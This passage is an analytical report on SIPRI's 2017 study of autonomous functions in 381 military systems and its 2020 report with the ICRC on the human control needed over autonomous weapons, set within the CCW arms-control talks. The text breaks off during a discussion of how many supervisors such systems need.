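# SIPRI's research on autonomy in weapon systems, 2017 to 2020

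## The dispute over autonomous weapons and SIPRI's way into it

An autonomous weapon system usually means a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own after a person activates it. Governments have argued since 2013 over whether international law should restrict or ban such weapons, and much of the argument has been about what counts as one. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute founded in 1966 to study armed conflict and disarmament, produced research on the subject for the diplomats involved. The two main results were a 2017 survey of what weapons already do without human input and a 2020 report, written with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), on the control that people must keep over them. Vincent Boulanin, a SIPRI researcher with a doctorate in political science, led the work.

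### From a thin mandate to formal talks

The diplomats meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty on weapons that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The treaty's restrictions are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gives the number of parties as 123. Opponents of autonomous weapons find the laser protocol an attractive precedent because states agreed on it in 1995 as a pre-emptive ban, after only two years of discussion.

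Two events in 2013 drew new attention to autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on developing them, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. UNA-UK, a British member of the coalition, linked the attention to both events. That November, the French ambassador who chaired the CCW's annual meeting proposed three days of expert talks for the following year, and the parties agreed to four within the week, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013). The mandate specified no outcome. Experts were only to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the term the Geneva talks have used ever since.

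UN Geneva (2014) reported record attendance at the first meeting, in May 2014. Two more followed in April 2015 and April 2016. Specialists gave presentations on technology, law, ethics and military use, and delegations responded. After the first two meetings, Boulanin (2016) found in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* that only 65 states had said anything on the subject. Some states turned down his interview requests because their positions were still at an early stage.

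He sorted the states that had a position into four camps. Nine supported a ban: Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Pakistan, Palestine and Zimbabwe. Another eighteen, including Germany and Japan, welcomed "meaningful human control" over the use of force as a framework for the talks. The British organisation Article 36 had coined the phrase. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, Canada and Australia saw military value in autonomy and wanted the experts to keep talking. China, India and Russia also saw military value in it but feared an arms race that would leave them further behind the United States.

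In December 2016 the parties formalised the talks by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), with ten days of meetings planned for 2017 under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the step in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban*, since earlier groups of this kind had led to negotiations on new protocols. This group was instructed only to write a report. Its first session was planned for April or August but depended on UN finances, and the experts did not meet until 13–17 November 2017 (Digital Watch, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*). By October 2017 the number of states calling for a pre-emptive ban had risen from nine to 19. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), most other states said they were not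 ready to discuss a ban because they were still working out what greater autonomy would mean.

### The law, and the person's place in the loop

Much of the disagreement concerns three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose means and methods that spare civilians.

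Supporters of a ban told the expert meetings that machines would never be able to follow these rules adequately. France, the United Kingdom and the United States thought it was too early to say. The Czech Republic and Israel suggested that machines might one day apply the rules better than soldiers do.

Proportionality looks like the hardest of them to automate, because someone has to weigh lives against military advantage case by case. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that legal writers generally agreed that no machine is likely to make that judgement on its own. Two of those writers, Jeffrey Thurnher and Michael Schmitt, thought a commander could instead do the weighing before launch and program the weapon with a maximum of acceptable collateral damage for each target, which would have to be conservative. The commander might also have to limit how long the weapon operates and where, because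 the assessment must still hold at the moment of attack. That is plausible over empty country but much less so in a town, where the military value of a target can change within minutes. If Thurnher and Schmitt are right, the same weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, which makes it hard to sort weapons into acceptable and unacceptable kinds.

People in the field also use a shorthand for the operator's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation.

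### Three definitions and one gun

In May 2014 the delegations meeting to discuss autonomous weapons could not agree on whether to try to define them. France called a definition "difficult and premature", and the United States thought it "imprudent if not impossible". Campaigners agreed with them, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 feared that the exercise would reduce the discussion to technicalities. China held that without a clear definition the talks would lack focus and reach no meaningful conclusion. Germany and France wanted at least a line between "autonomous" and merely "automated" weapons, which, as Boulanin noted, would arguably keep systems already in service out of the discussion. Sweden doubted that such a line exists, since it saw automation and autonomy as a continuum.

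Several governments and organisations had definitions of their own all the same. Three from Boulanin and Verbruggen's collection show how far apart they were.

| Source of the definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2012 | Once activated, it selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator" | The operator's role |
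| British Ministry of Defence, 2017 | It understands "higher-level" intent and direction, and can decide on a course of action to bring about a desired result | The sophistication of the machine |
| ICRC, 2015 | It has autonomy in its "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets | The task |

The American definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. British doctrine from 2011, by contrast, called a system only "automated" if it logically followed a set of rules without a human level of understanding of its situation. The ICRC reads its two functions broadly, so that selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it.

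The Phalanx is an American gun that defends ships at close range against incoming missiles and fast attack craft. When its radar detects an object, its computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path, and whether its speed is within a range that the crew can adjust. The gun engages only objects that pass these checks. If several do, weapons of this type generally fire first at the most imminent threat. The crew can halt the firing at any point but has very little time to do so. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that such last-ditch defences normally run with a human on the loop.

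The Phalanx in that mode is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because it selects and engages targets without further input, even though the operator can override it. It is not autonomous under the British definition, because it only applies simple rules about distance, path and speed and cannot understand intent. It is autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because it searches for, tracks and attacks targets without a person. Air defence systems typically also have a mode in which the operator must approve every launch, and a Phalanx in that mode would not be autonomous under any of the three definitions.

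Under the British definition, no autonomous weapon was in service in 2017, so a ban would not have required any navy to give up a weapon. Under the other two definitions, navies had relied on autonomous weapons for decades. The definition also affects what states commit to when they disavow such weapons. At the 2015 meeting, the United Kingdom was one of several arms producers that declared they were not developing LAWS and did not intend to. That declaration commits a state to little if only a machine with human-like understanding would qualify.

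### SIPRI's "reality check"

SIPRI started its project on autonomy in February 2016, between the second and third expert meetings, with Boulanin as principal investigator. Maaike Verbruggen, who had a master's degree in peace and conflict studies, joined as research assistant that April and became co-author of the final study. They wrote for CCW delegates and interested members of civil society, and promised them a "reality check". They reasoned that before anyone designed controls, someone should establish how autonomy works, which weapons have it, and what drives or hinders its spread.

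SIPRI planned four working papers, followed by a final report in early 2017. Two of the papers came out in December 2016. The first, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin 2016), is a primer that responded to requests from several states for a clearer account of autonomy. Boulanin explained that any autonomous machine senses its surroundings, decides and acts. The deciding can be very crude, as in a landmine, which follows a single rule to detonate if the weight on it falls between two values. More elaborate systems compare the likely consequences of several actions and pick the one that best serves a goal, though they too do only what their programming allows. Most of the difficulty lies in the software, and in whether a programmer can express the task mathematically. Boulanin thought it debatable whether proportionality and precautions could, or should, ever be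 expressed this way. He concluded that whether guns like the Phalanx are autonomous is "a matter of perspective".

The second paper deals with a concern raised by several delegations that a new protocol would hamper civilian technology. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Innovation Ecosystem Driving the Advance of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, traced the relevant research through universities, government laboratories and companies. He found that basic and applied research is often not distinctly civilian or military. Civilian and military work usually diverge at the development stage, when engineers build in what a particular user needs, so regulators should watch that stage most closely. He added that the paper argued neither for nor against a protocol.

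Two chapters of the final study cover the topics planned for the other two papers, the capabilities of existing weapons and the politics of adopting them. The study appeared in November 2017, the month the GGE first met, and draws on literature, expert interviews and a dataset of 381 military systems.

The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the work. All four countries held a middle position in the debate, welcoming meaningful human control but not supporting a ban. One of the study's main recommendations, that delegates stop concentrating on "full" autonomy and ask how autonomy changes human control, is close to the funders' existing position. Boulanin and Verbruggen state that the views are theirs alone, and the overlap is not evidence of pressure from the funders.

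### Asking about functions

SIPRI took no side in the dispute over definitions. Boulanin and Verbruggen adopted what they call a functional approach, examining which tasks within a weapon run without human input and leaving aside whether the weapon as a whole should be called autonomous. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research had already discussed autonomy in these terms in 2014, and the ICRC had proposed the approach to the CCW meeting of April 2015.

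Their first reason is that a single weapon can combine very different degrees of autonomy. It may navigate alone but need a person's approval to fire, and the operator's power to intervene can change during a mission. An overall grade would hide these differences. The functions also differ in the risk they carry, and few people worry about an aircraft that lands itself. The approach also allowed SIPRI to study a wide range of military systems, whereas a strict definition would have left it with few or none. A US defence advisory board had reached a similar view in 2012, when it called defining levels of autonomy a waste of time and money.

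For the Phalanx, the method gives a short description that a British and an American delegate could both accept. The system detects, tracks and ranks threats autonomously. In one of its two modes, it also fires autonomously, under supervision. A commander decides whether to switch it on.

The main objection is that a ban needs a clearly defined category, and this method may blur it. Boulanin himself had written that states must define the scope of their discussion before any arms control negotiation, and that autonomy, unlike landmines or blinding lasers, is technically diffuse, a function that can appear almost anywhere in a network of systems. If the talks cover "autonomy in weapon systems" at large, they include autopilots and fault detection along with target selection, and it becomes harder to identify what should be prohibited. SIPRI's advice to look beyond targeting, at swarms and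 intelligence processing, widens the scope further, which could suit states in no hurry to negotiate.

The objection is strong against the broad version of the functional approach but weaker against the ICRC's version, which defines a category of weapons with autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. That category includes the Phalanx, however, which has raised only limited concern because it mostly defends ships against objects in fairly predictable surroundings. A treaty based on the ICRC's category would therefore need further conditions on the kinds of target, the place and duration of use, and the operator's power to intervene. It would prohibit certain ways of building and using weapons, whereas the laser protocol could simply name a device. Drafting such conditions requires detailed knowledge of what weapons in service can already do, and delegates had little of it in 2016.

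## The 2017 study: what 381 military systems could do on their own

To find out what weapons already did without human input, Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled a list of military systems with at least one autonomous function. By April 2017 the list had 381 entries. They concentrated on 12 large arms producers: the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India, Sweden and China. The list covered both weapons and unarmed robots, whether in service or in development. The autonomous functions included moving, targeting, gathering intelligence, working with other systems and monitoring the system's own condition.

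All the data came from open sources, including company websites, press releases, trade guides, newspapers, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos. SIPRI aimed to find three independent sources for each system, which proved hard, and used a colour code to grade the reliability of the information. Because manufacturers have reason to talk up their products and armed forces have reason to keep quiet about how they use them, the data are better evidence of what a weapon is supposed to do than of what soldiers let it do.

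SIPRI's dataset also leaves out a large category, guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because cataloguing them would have been a study in itself. SIPRI instead referred readers to a 2016 dataset by the researcher Heather Roff. Boulanin and Verbruggen did not claim that the rest of their dataset was complete either, so their counts do not show what share of the world's weapons is autonomous.

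### From 381 to 49

Over half of the 381 systems, 195, are unarmed. Another 175 are armed, and SIPRI could not determine whether the remaining 11 carry weapons. Movement is the most common autonomous function. Of the 336 mobile systems, 277 can move with some autonomy, though it is usually limited, since most of them follow coordinates entered by an operator.

Autonomy in targeting is rarer, found in 154 systems. In 50 of these, software helps to find and track targets, but a person decides whether to fire. Another 49 can attack without a person's direct involvement. SIPRI could not establish whether 31 more, mostly air defence systems, can attack by themselves. The other 24 are surveillance machines that pass target information to someone else. Of these, 23 are unarmed, and it is unclear whether the remaining one is armed.

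The total of 381 can easily mislead. Donaldson, Carver and Allde (2018) wrote in *Killer robots*, a briefing for UNA-UK, that SIPRI had identified "at least 381 autonomous systems", though they added that only 175 were weapons, most of them remote-controlled drones. Shortening this to "381 autonomous weapons" counts unarmed drones that land themselves as weapons. The relevant number for the dispute in Geneva is 49, about one entry in eight.

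The study's appendix names the systems with autonomous engagement, so a reader can check that figure.

| Type of system | Able to attack on its own | Of these, no user listed |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence | 19 | 2 |
| Active protection for vehicles | 17 | 5 |
| Loitering weapons | 9 | 5 |
| Robotic sentry guns | 3 | 1 |
| Taranis, a British experimental combat drone | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 14 |

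The sum is right, but the figure is less certain than it looks. Fourteen of the systems had no user, including five loitering weapons whose developers had cancelled them. Two of the three sentry guns arguably should not be counted, because according to the study's text they could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took over. On the other hand, the 19 air defence systems do not include Israel's Iron Dome or the Dutch Goalkeeper, although Boulanin and Verbruggen describe air defence systems in general as having a mode in which they fire under supervision. Without the two sentry guns, the total lies between 47 and 78, depending on how many of the 31 unclear cases are counted.

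### How a machine recognises a target

These weapons use automatic target recognition (ATR) software, which dates from the 1970s and has worked the same way ever since. A sensor collects data, and the program compares patterns in it with a stored library of target signatures. The criteria are simple, such as shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and sound for a submarine. If several objects match, the program ranks them by rules that people set beforehand. The software cannot learn new signatures once it is deployed.

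Automatic target recognition (ATR) works for large, distinctive military objects in good weather against a plain background. False detections rise sharply in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. ATR applies the legal rule of distinction only crudely, by ignoring objects that do not match its predefined targets. It cannot tell whether civilians are near a target and, with one known exception, cannot recognise a surrender. The exception, a South Korean sentry gun called the SGR-A1, could reportedly detect raised arms.

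Boulanin and Verbruggen blamed the slow progress in automatic target recognition (ATR) on two problems. Developers need many examples of each target in different weather and against different backgrounds, but armed forces often classify such data. Machine learning could help a program learn from examples to tell a tank from a school bus, but engineers struggle to understand what the program has learned and so cannot predict how it will react to unfamiliar data. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a lion so slightly that people could not see the change, and a vision program labelled it a library. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that in 2017 machine learning for ATR was still confined to experimental research.

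In SIPRI's launch statement, Verbruggen said that "given the limitations of current technology" people had to remain the arbiters of targeting decisions. That argument gets weaker as the software improves, while the legal case for human control weakens less, if at all.

### What the weapons detect and what people do

Air defence systems are the most widespread weapons that can fire on their own. Bell Laboratories and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic one, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Air defence systems still work on the same principle, and they typically check a target's path and speed, as the Phalanx does. The British Rapier takes six seconds from detection to launch. Iron Dome also calculates where a rocket will land, and can suggest not intercepting it if nothing of value is there.

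Crews generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system to keep those aircraft out of the firing zone. Many missile defence systems also send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer, but an aircraft that doesn't answer is not necessarily hostile. As with the Phalanx, an operator approves each launch or supervises the firing. Operators make mistakes too, as the American crew did when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

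At least 89 countries had such systems, and 63 had more than one type. In their conclusions, Boulanin and Verbruggen use 89 as the number of countries that have, or are developing, weapons able to find and attack targets autonomously. But their map of the same countries includes "semi-automatic" air defences, so fewer may have a truly autonomous firing mode.

Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Their radar, infrared or ultraviolet sensors detect an incoming rocket or missile, and the system fires a small rocket or a shotgun-like blast at it. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away, while one that needs half a millisecond can stop one launched from within 10 metres.

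No crew can approve an interception at that speed, or even follow it. Boulanin and Verbruggen say the defensive weapons operate under human supervision, but for these 17 models that means little more than someone inside the vehicle being able to switch the system off. The United States pioneered the technology but had not fielded it by 2017, partly because the explosive rounds might kill nearby civilians or its own soldiers. Israel used its Trophy system in Gaza in 2014 and reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in its 2006 war in Lebanon. The system reportedly caused no civilian casualties.

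Robotic sentry guns are the only weapons in the study that use automatic target recognition (ATR) to detect people. The three models are the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II from South Korea and the Sentry Tech from Israel. They detect people mainly by heat and movement and cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The Super aEgis II can supposedly lock on to a human-sized target at 3 kilometres in daylight and 2.2 kilometres at night.

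DODAAM, the gun's maker, designed it to do everything itself, including warning the person through a loudspeaker and firing. Prospective buyers reportedly worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. According to the company, every user at the time had chosen that mode. The gun still had its autonomous modes, so whether a human had to order each shot depended on the setting the user chose.

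Most guided munitions home in on a target that a person has already chosen. Boulanin and Verbruggen discuss a few that select their own targets, although these are not in the dataset. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone flies to an area that its operator has assigned and searches it with radar for armoured vehicles, reportedly rejecting cars, buses and buildings. It needs no human input after launch, though an operator can guide it with a laser. Norway's Naval Strike Missile compares infrared images with stored models of ships. Kongsberg, its maker, claims that the chance of it hitting a civilian ship is close to zero.

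Loitering weapons are expendable drones that circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. Most were under remote control. Only four operational models, all Israeli, could find and attack targets on their own: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. In autonomous mode, they attack air defence radars. The drone flies to a set area, searches for radar signals and ranks the targets it finds by rules its operators programmed. If it can't find the preferred target, it moves on to a secondary one. The Harpy NG can do this for nine hours.

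The original Harpy can only operate autonomously. When a newer model attacks a vehicle or another high-value target, an operator usually watches through a camera and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop this way in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting six Armenian military targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

One of the study's main findings is that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to acquire and engage targets autonomously. The study's pages on the Brimstone missile contradict this. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the missile works "very much like loitering weapons" in this respect, and their appendix lists it as complete in 2008, with two users. The finding holds within the dataset only because SIPRI had left the missiles out.

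### Why armed forces wanted more autonomy, and what held them back

SIPRI read the defence strategies of the ten largest arms-producing countries and China. Only the United States had officially put autonomy at the centre of its plans, in a 2015 initiative known as the Third Offset Strategy. It had twice before used new technology to offset an opponent's strengths, first with small nuclear weapons and then with precision-guided weapons. The third strategy relied on artificial intelligence and autonomy, and Russia and China seemed to be reacting to it.

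Autonomy appeals to militaries because machines react faster than people and do not get tired, and autonomous ones can keep working where jamming or deep water cuts the radio link. It may also save on personnel, although Boulanin and Verbruggen call that debatable. American officials said they wanted machines to complement human decisions and that full autonomy was not the goal.

The obstacles were more varied. Existing test methods could certify only low levels of autonomy, and nobody had a good way to verify a system that keeps learning. Many soldiers did not trust the machines, and some saw them as a threat to their profession. Law, public opposition and tight budgets were also obstacles. The best evidence that such resistance had an effect is that Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all started work on loitering weapons that would attack autonomously, then cancelled them.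 Cost and technical problems contributed, but so did controversy over machine targeting, and the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. The buyers of the Super aEgis II had a similar worry about control.

Civilian industry led innovation in autonomy. Alphabet, Amazon, Baidu and carmakers such as Toyota could spend far more on the relevant research than arms companies. Arms companies were still needed because many civilian firms had little interest in military contracts, and because civilian products usually have to be modified to withstand an enemy's attempts to jam or deceive them. Terrorists might accept less capable systems, and Boulanin and Verbruggen warned that nearly all the hardware for an autonomous robot was already on sale and that a small group could adapt it.

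### What has changed since 2017

SIPRI promised to put the dataset on its website in November 2017. The web page for Boulanin and Verbruggen's study doesn't mention a dataset, and SIPRI's list of its databases, as of November 2025, includes none on autonomy. The dataset may have been online for a time. The appendix is still public, which is enough to check the total of 49 but not most of the other totals. There is no sign of a second edition, and SIPRI's later publications on autonomous weapons turned to law, responsibility and human control. Anyone who wants to know what has changed since 2017 has to combine other sources, most of them less systematic.

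Of the study's judgements, the one on machine learning has held up worst. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought machine learning was unlikely to reach deployed weapons in the near future unless engineers solved the problem of verification. Some companies were already promising such weapons. Donaldson and colleagues quote a July 2017 announcement by the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov of a "fully automated combat module" whose neural networks identify targets and make decisions, though the announcement does not show that the module was in service. In May 2024, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a paper critical of the trend, described military and industry groups as having "already begun to deploy" a new generation of AI-guided autonomous weapons.

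The clearest case is Ukraine, where both sides have fitted small attack drones with image-recognition software that keeps tracking a target over the last stretch of the flight, after jamming has cut the pilot's link. The pilot has usually picked the target first, so many of these drones would not count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. But the software is part of the attack and is no longer experimental. Armed forces at war probably accepted a risk that peacetime buyers would not, since it seems unlikely that engineers had solved verification first.

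It is harder to say how many offensive weapons now select their own targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2021) presented ten newer systems, including a loitering munition called Drone 40, an uncrewed boat and an uncrewed aircraft. It contrasted them with older weapons, which were mostly defensive, often fixed in place and close to their operators. The campaign chose the ten as instructive examples, and their selection does not establish that all of them attack without a person.

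In their *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts looked more closely at 24 loitering munitions from around the world. The catalogue is a sample of loitering munitions, not a count of those that attack on their own, so the difference between its 24 and SIPRI's nine does not measure growth. Like SIPRI, Bode and Watts found that public sources are vague and sometimes contradictory, and that a weapon may have autonomous features its users never switch on. They write that they cannot claim to know whether armed forces have fielded these capabilities.

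Swarms were at the demonstration stage in 2017. In the largest test that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, three American fighter jets released 103 tiny surveillance drones that flew as a group. In another, one operator supervised 13 boats as they surrounded a vessel. No armed force was using such a system yet, though many experts expected that to change within years. Coordinated drones have since flown in combat in Ukraine, in far smaller groups than in the American test. The experts were roughly right about the timing, although this does not extend to large swarms that divide up targets among themselves.

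There is little doubt that autonomy in weapons is growing. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who wrote in February 2026 of "accelerating efforts of militaries worldwide to integrate AI". Those efforts cover much more than weapons, so the quote doesn't show how many weapons attack on their own. One of SIPRI's forecasts has held up well. Boulanin and Verbruggen expected small, cheap platforms to drive the spread of autonomy in the short term because so many armed forces could afford them, and the drones over Ukraine are small and cheap.

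## The 2020 report with the Red Cross: three kinds of human control

Boulanin and Verbruggen had advised diplomats to ask how autonomy changes human control. SIPRI and the ICRC studied that question together and held a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, with 29 speakers and participants. The group worked through realistic hypothetical missions on land, at sea and in the air, varying the surroundings, the targets and the technology to see which controls each mission needed. They found that no single combination of controls fits every case.

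Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) published the results the following June in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They list what varied in the missions but do not describe the missions, so readers cannot check how the participants reached their conclusions. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, three of the four that had funded the 2017 study, paid for the project.

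### A weapon that its surroundings set off

An autonomous weapon applies force when its sensor readings match a target profile. The person who activates it cannot know exactly what will match the profile, when or where, whereas someone who fires a rifle picks the target and the moment. "The user does not know or choose the specific target," Boulanin said when SIPRI (2020) announced the report.

Boulanin and colleagues see three legal difficulties in this. One, which they call the numbers challenge, is that international humanitarian law requires value judgements, while the weapon has only measurements. A user who relies too heavily on sensor data may fail to weigh proportionality at all.

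The context challenge, which Thurnher and Schmitt also faced, is that a judgement made before launch may be out of date by the time of the strike. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. Some think it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. On that view, the duty to call off an attack when circumstances change also applies from activation, however long the search lasts.

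The predictability challenge is that people are only allowed to use weapons whose effects they can limit, and to do that they must be able to foresee those effects. Even a simple weapon with fixed rules can have unexpected effects, because its surroundings vary. Software that keeps learning after activation makes the effects even harder to foresee, since the weapon's own behaviour may change too.

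### Ethical and military reasons for control

The ethical case has two versions. The results-driven version depends on whether an autonomous weapon would cause more or less harm than the alternatives, so the answer can differ from one attack to the next and from person to person. A commander may feel obliged to use the weapon to protect soldiers, while the people living nearby care most about the risk to themselves.

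In the process-driven version, how someone decides to kill matters in itself. A person must make that decision, be able to give reasons for it and answer for it afterwards. Heyns told the 2016 CCW meeting that machine targeting turns people into "zeros and ones". Programming a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag would not meet this objection, because the user would still lose the freedom to show mercy when the law does not require it. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that a strict process-driven approach would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that fire only at unoccupied military objects, such as missiles.

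Armed forces have their own reasons to want control. An intelligent enemy can trick an autonomous system, and the system cannot adapt to situations that its programmers did not foresee, which puts friendly troops at risk. It also cannot take the wider strategy into account. Several military experts told the GGE that armed forces see no use for a "fully" autonomous weapon and would always want some form of control. This assurance commits them to little, because an on switch is also a form of control.

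### The controls and the test

Boulanin and colleagues sort the possible limits into three kinds.

| Kind of control | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the weapon's parameters of use | Limits on target types, area, duration and munitions; lists of protected sites; automatic shutdown outside set limits | A target can lose its military status while its sensor readings stay the same |
| On the environment of use | Exclusion zones at sea and in the air; fences, signs and spoken warnings on land | Hard to enforce in populated areas |
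| Through human–machine interaction | Live supervision; power to veto an attack or switch the weapon off; training | Attention fades, and an enemy can jam the link |

They expect most situations to require all three kinds of control, with stricter limits of one kind where another is weak. Landmines show the risk of relying too much on one kind. Nobody can supervise a mine after laying it, so armies relied on fences and warning signs. These did not protect civilians well enough, and states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

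The controls are meant to meet two requirements. The user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate. The user must also exercise judgement and intent in each attack, which requires real influence over what the weapon does. A user who approves the computer's choices without scrutiny does not meet the second requirement. Boulanin and colleagues describe a weapon used this way as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. They do not quantify "reasonable certainty", and they think that writing technical detail into the rules might be counterproductive.

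They also insist that control during the attack matters most. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* gives more weight to earlier stages, including designers' work and the decisions of the planner who sends the weapon into an area. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, argues that this earlier input cannot replace control while a weapon is in use, and that weapons may have to run at human speed to make such control possible.

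The legal review connects the two positions. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the British campaign group is named, requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote a separate SIPRI report on these reviews in 2017. In the 2020 scheme, the reviewers make a first estimate of how much human control the weapon will need. If they conclude that someone must supervise it, the engineers can still design its controls and displays for supervision.

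### Two illustrations

One example is a ship's gun like the Phalanx, which fires at incoming missiles. Its target profile is narrow, and a missile is a military object with nobody on board. The crew activates the gun when it expects an attack, and on the open sea the navy can warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay away. Supervision adds little because the crew has only seconds to react. Boulanin and colleagues accept this weak supervision for a ship facing many missiles at once, provided that tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings compensate for it.

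The gun therefore passes the first part of the test in open water, though less clearly in a busy strait. Whether it passes the second part depends on what counts as an attack. If the attack starts at activation and covers the whole engagement, the commander exercises judgement by switching the gun on against a particular threat. If every burst of fire is a separate attack, nobody exercises judgement over most attacks.

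As another illustration, a loitering weapon that spent several hours searching for vehicles near a town would fail the first part of the test. The user could not predict how many vehicles would match the profile, who would be in them or who would be standing next to them. Soldiers and civilians may drive the same models. An army cannot fence off traffic in a town it does not hold, the supervisor's attention would fade, and the enemy might jam the link.

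The user could limit the search to tanks, shorten it to a few minutes, keep the weapon over an empty stretch of road and program it to abort if the link drops. These limits address most of the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle, but if a tank is parked beside a school, someone still has to see the surroundings and have time to call off the strike. If a person properly checks each target and approves each strike, the weapon is remote-controlled and no longer autonomous by SIPRI's definition. The framework therefore comes close to prohibiting the autonomous mode near towns, although Boulanin and colleagues don't say so. They do cite the ICRC's serious doubts that autonomous weapons can comply with the law over large areas, for long periods or in changeable surroundings.

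### Why a supervisor is not enough

Boulanin and colleagues write that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision, but they contradict this by treating landmines as autonomous weapons and claiming supervision only for "most" loitering weapons. Supervision is certainly common, though, and they devote several pages to how poorly people supervise.

Operators who find a machine reliable tend to stop checking it, which researchers call over-trust or automation bias. If the machine has often been wrong, they may ignore it when it is right, which is under-trust. An operator who has only been watching may also not understand a crisis quickly enough to take over. This problem has arisen in airline accidents in which the autopilot suddenly handed control back to the pilots, such as the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

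Boulanin and colleagues cite the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 as an example of under-trust. Bode and Watts reconstruct it in more detail in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). The American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis air defence system correctly tracked the plane as climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

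Part of the confusion may have come from the computer, which had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American aircraft landing elsewhere. The captain fired about four minutes after the plane first appeared on radar, killing all 290 people on board. A nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data, and its captain did not fire.

Bode and Watts object to the label "under-trust", though they use it themselves a few pages later. Their objection seems right. In their account, the crew misread a complicated display under stress, and nothing in it suggests that the crew distrusted the computer. People made the decision to fire, so the case is evidence that a human decision can be badly informed, which is a problem for anyone who treats the operator's approval as sufficient.

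The American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three people. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the system's identification query. The crew had about a minute to decide. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training, and the army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the software.

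Boulanin and colleagues attribute the Patriot incidents to operators who could not resume active control in time, while Bode and Watts put more weight on over-trust. Both probably contributed. The Tornado case also casts some doubt on the idea that one kind of control can make up for another. The target profile was too broad because its designers had based it on radar-homing missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The identification query also failed, and the supervisors could not make up for either problem. After the incidents, the US military required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the air force before firing, but ballistic missiles arrive so quickly that this requirement effectively took the system out of use.

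One possible remedy is to employ more supervisors. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing rule by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

humans needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

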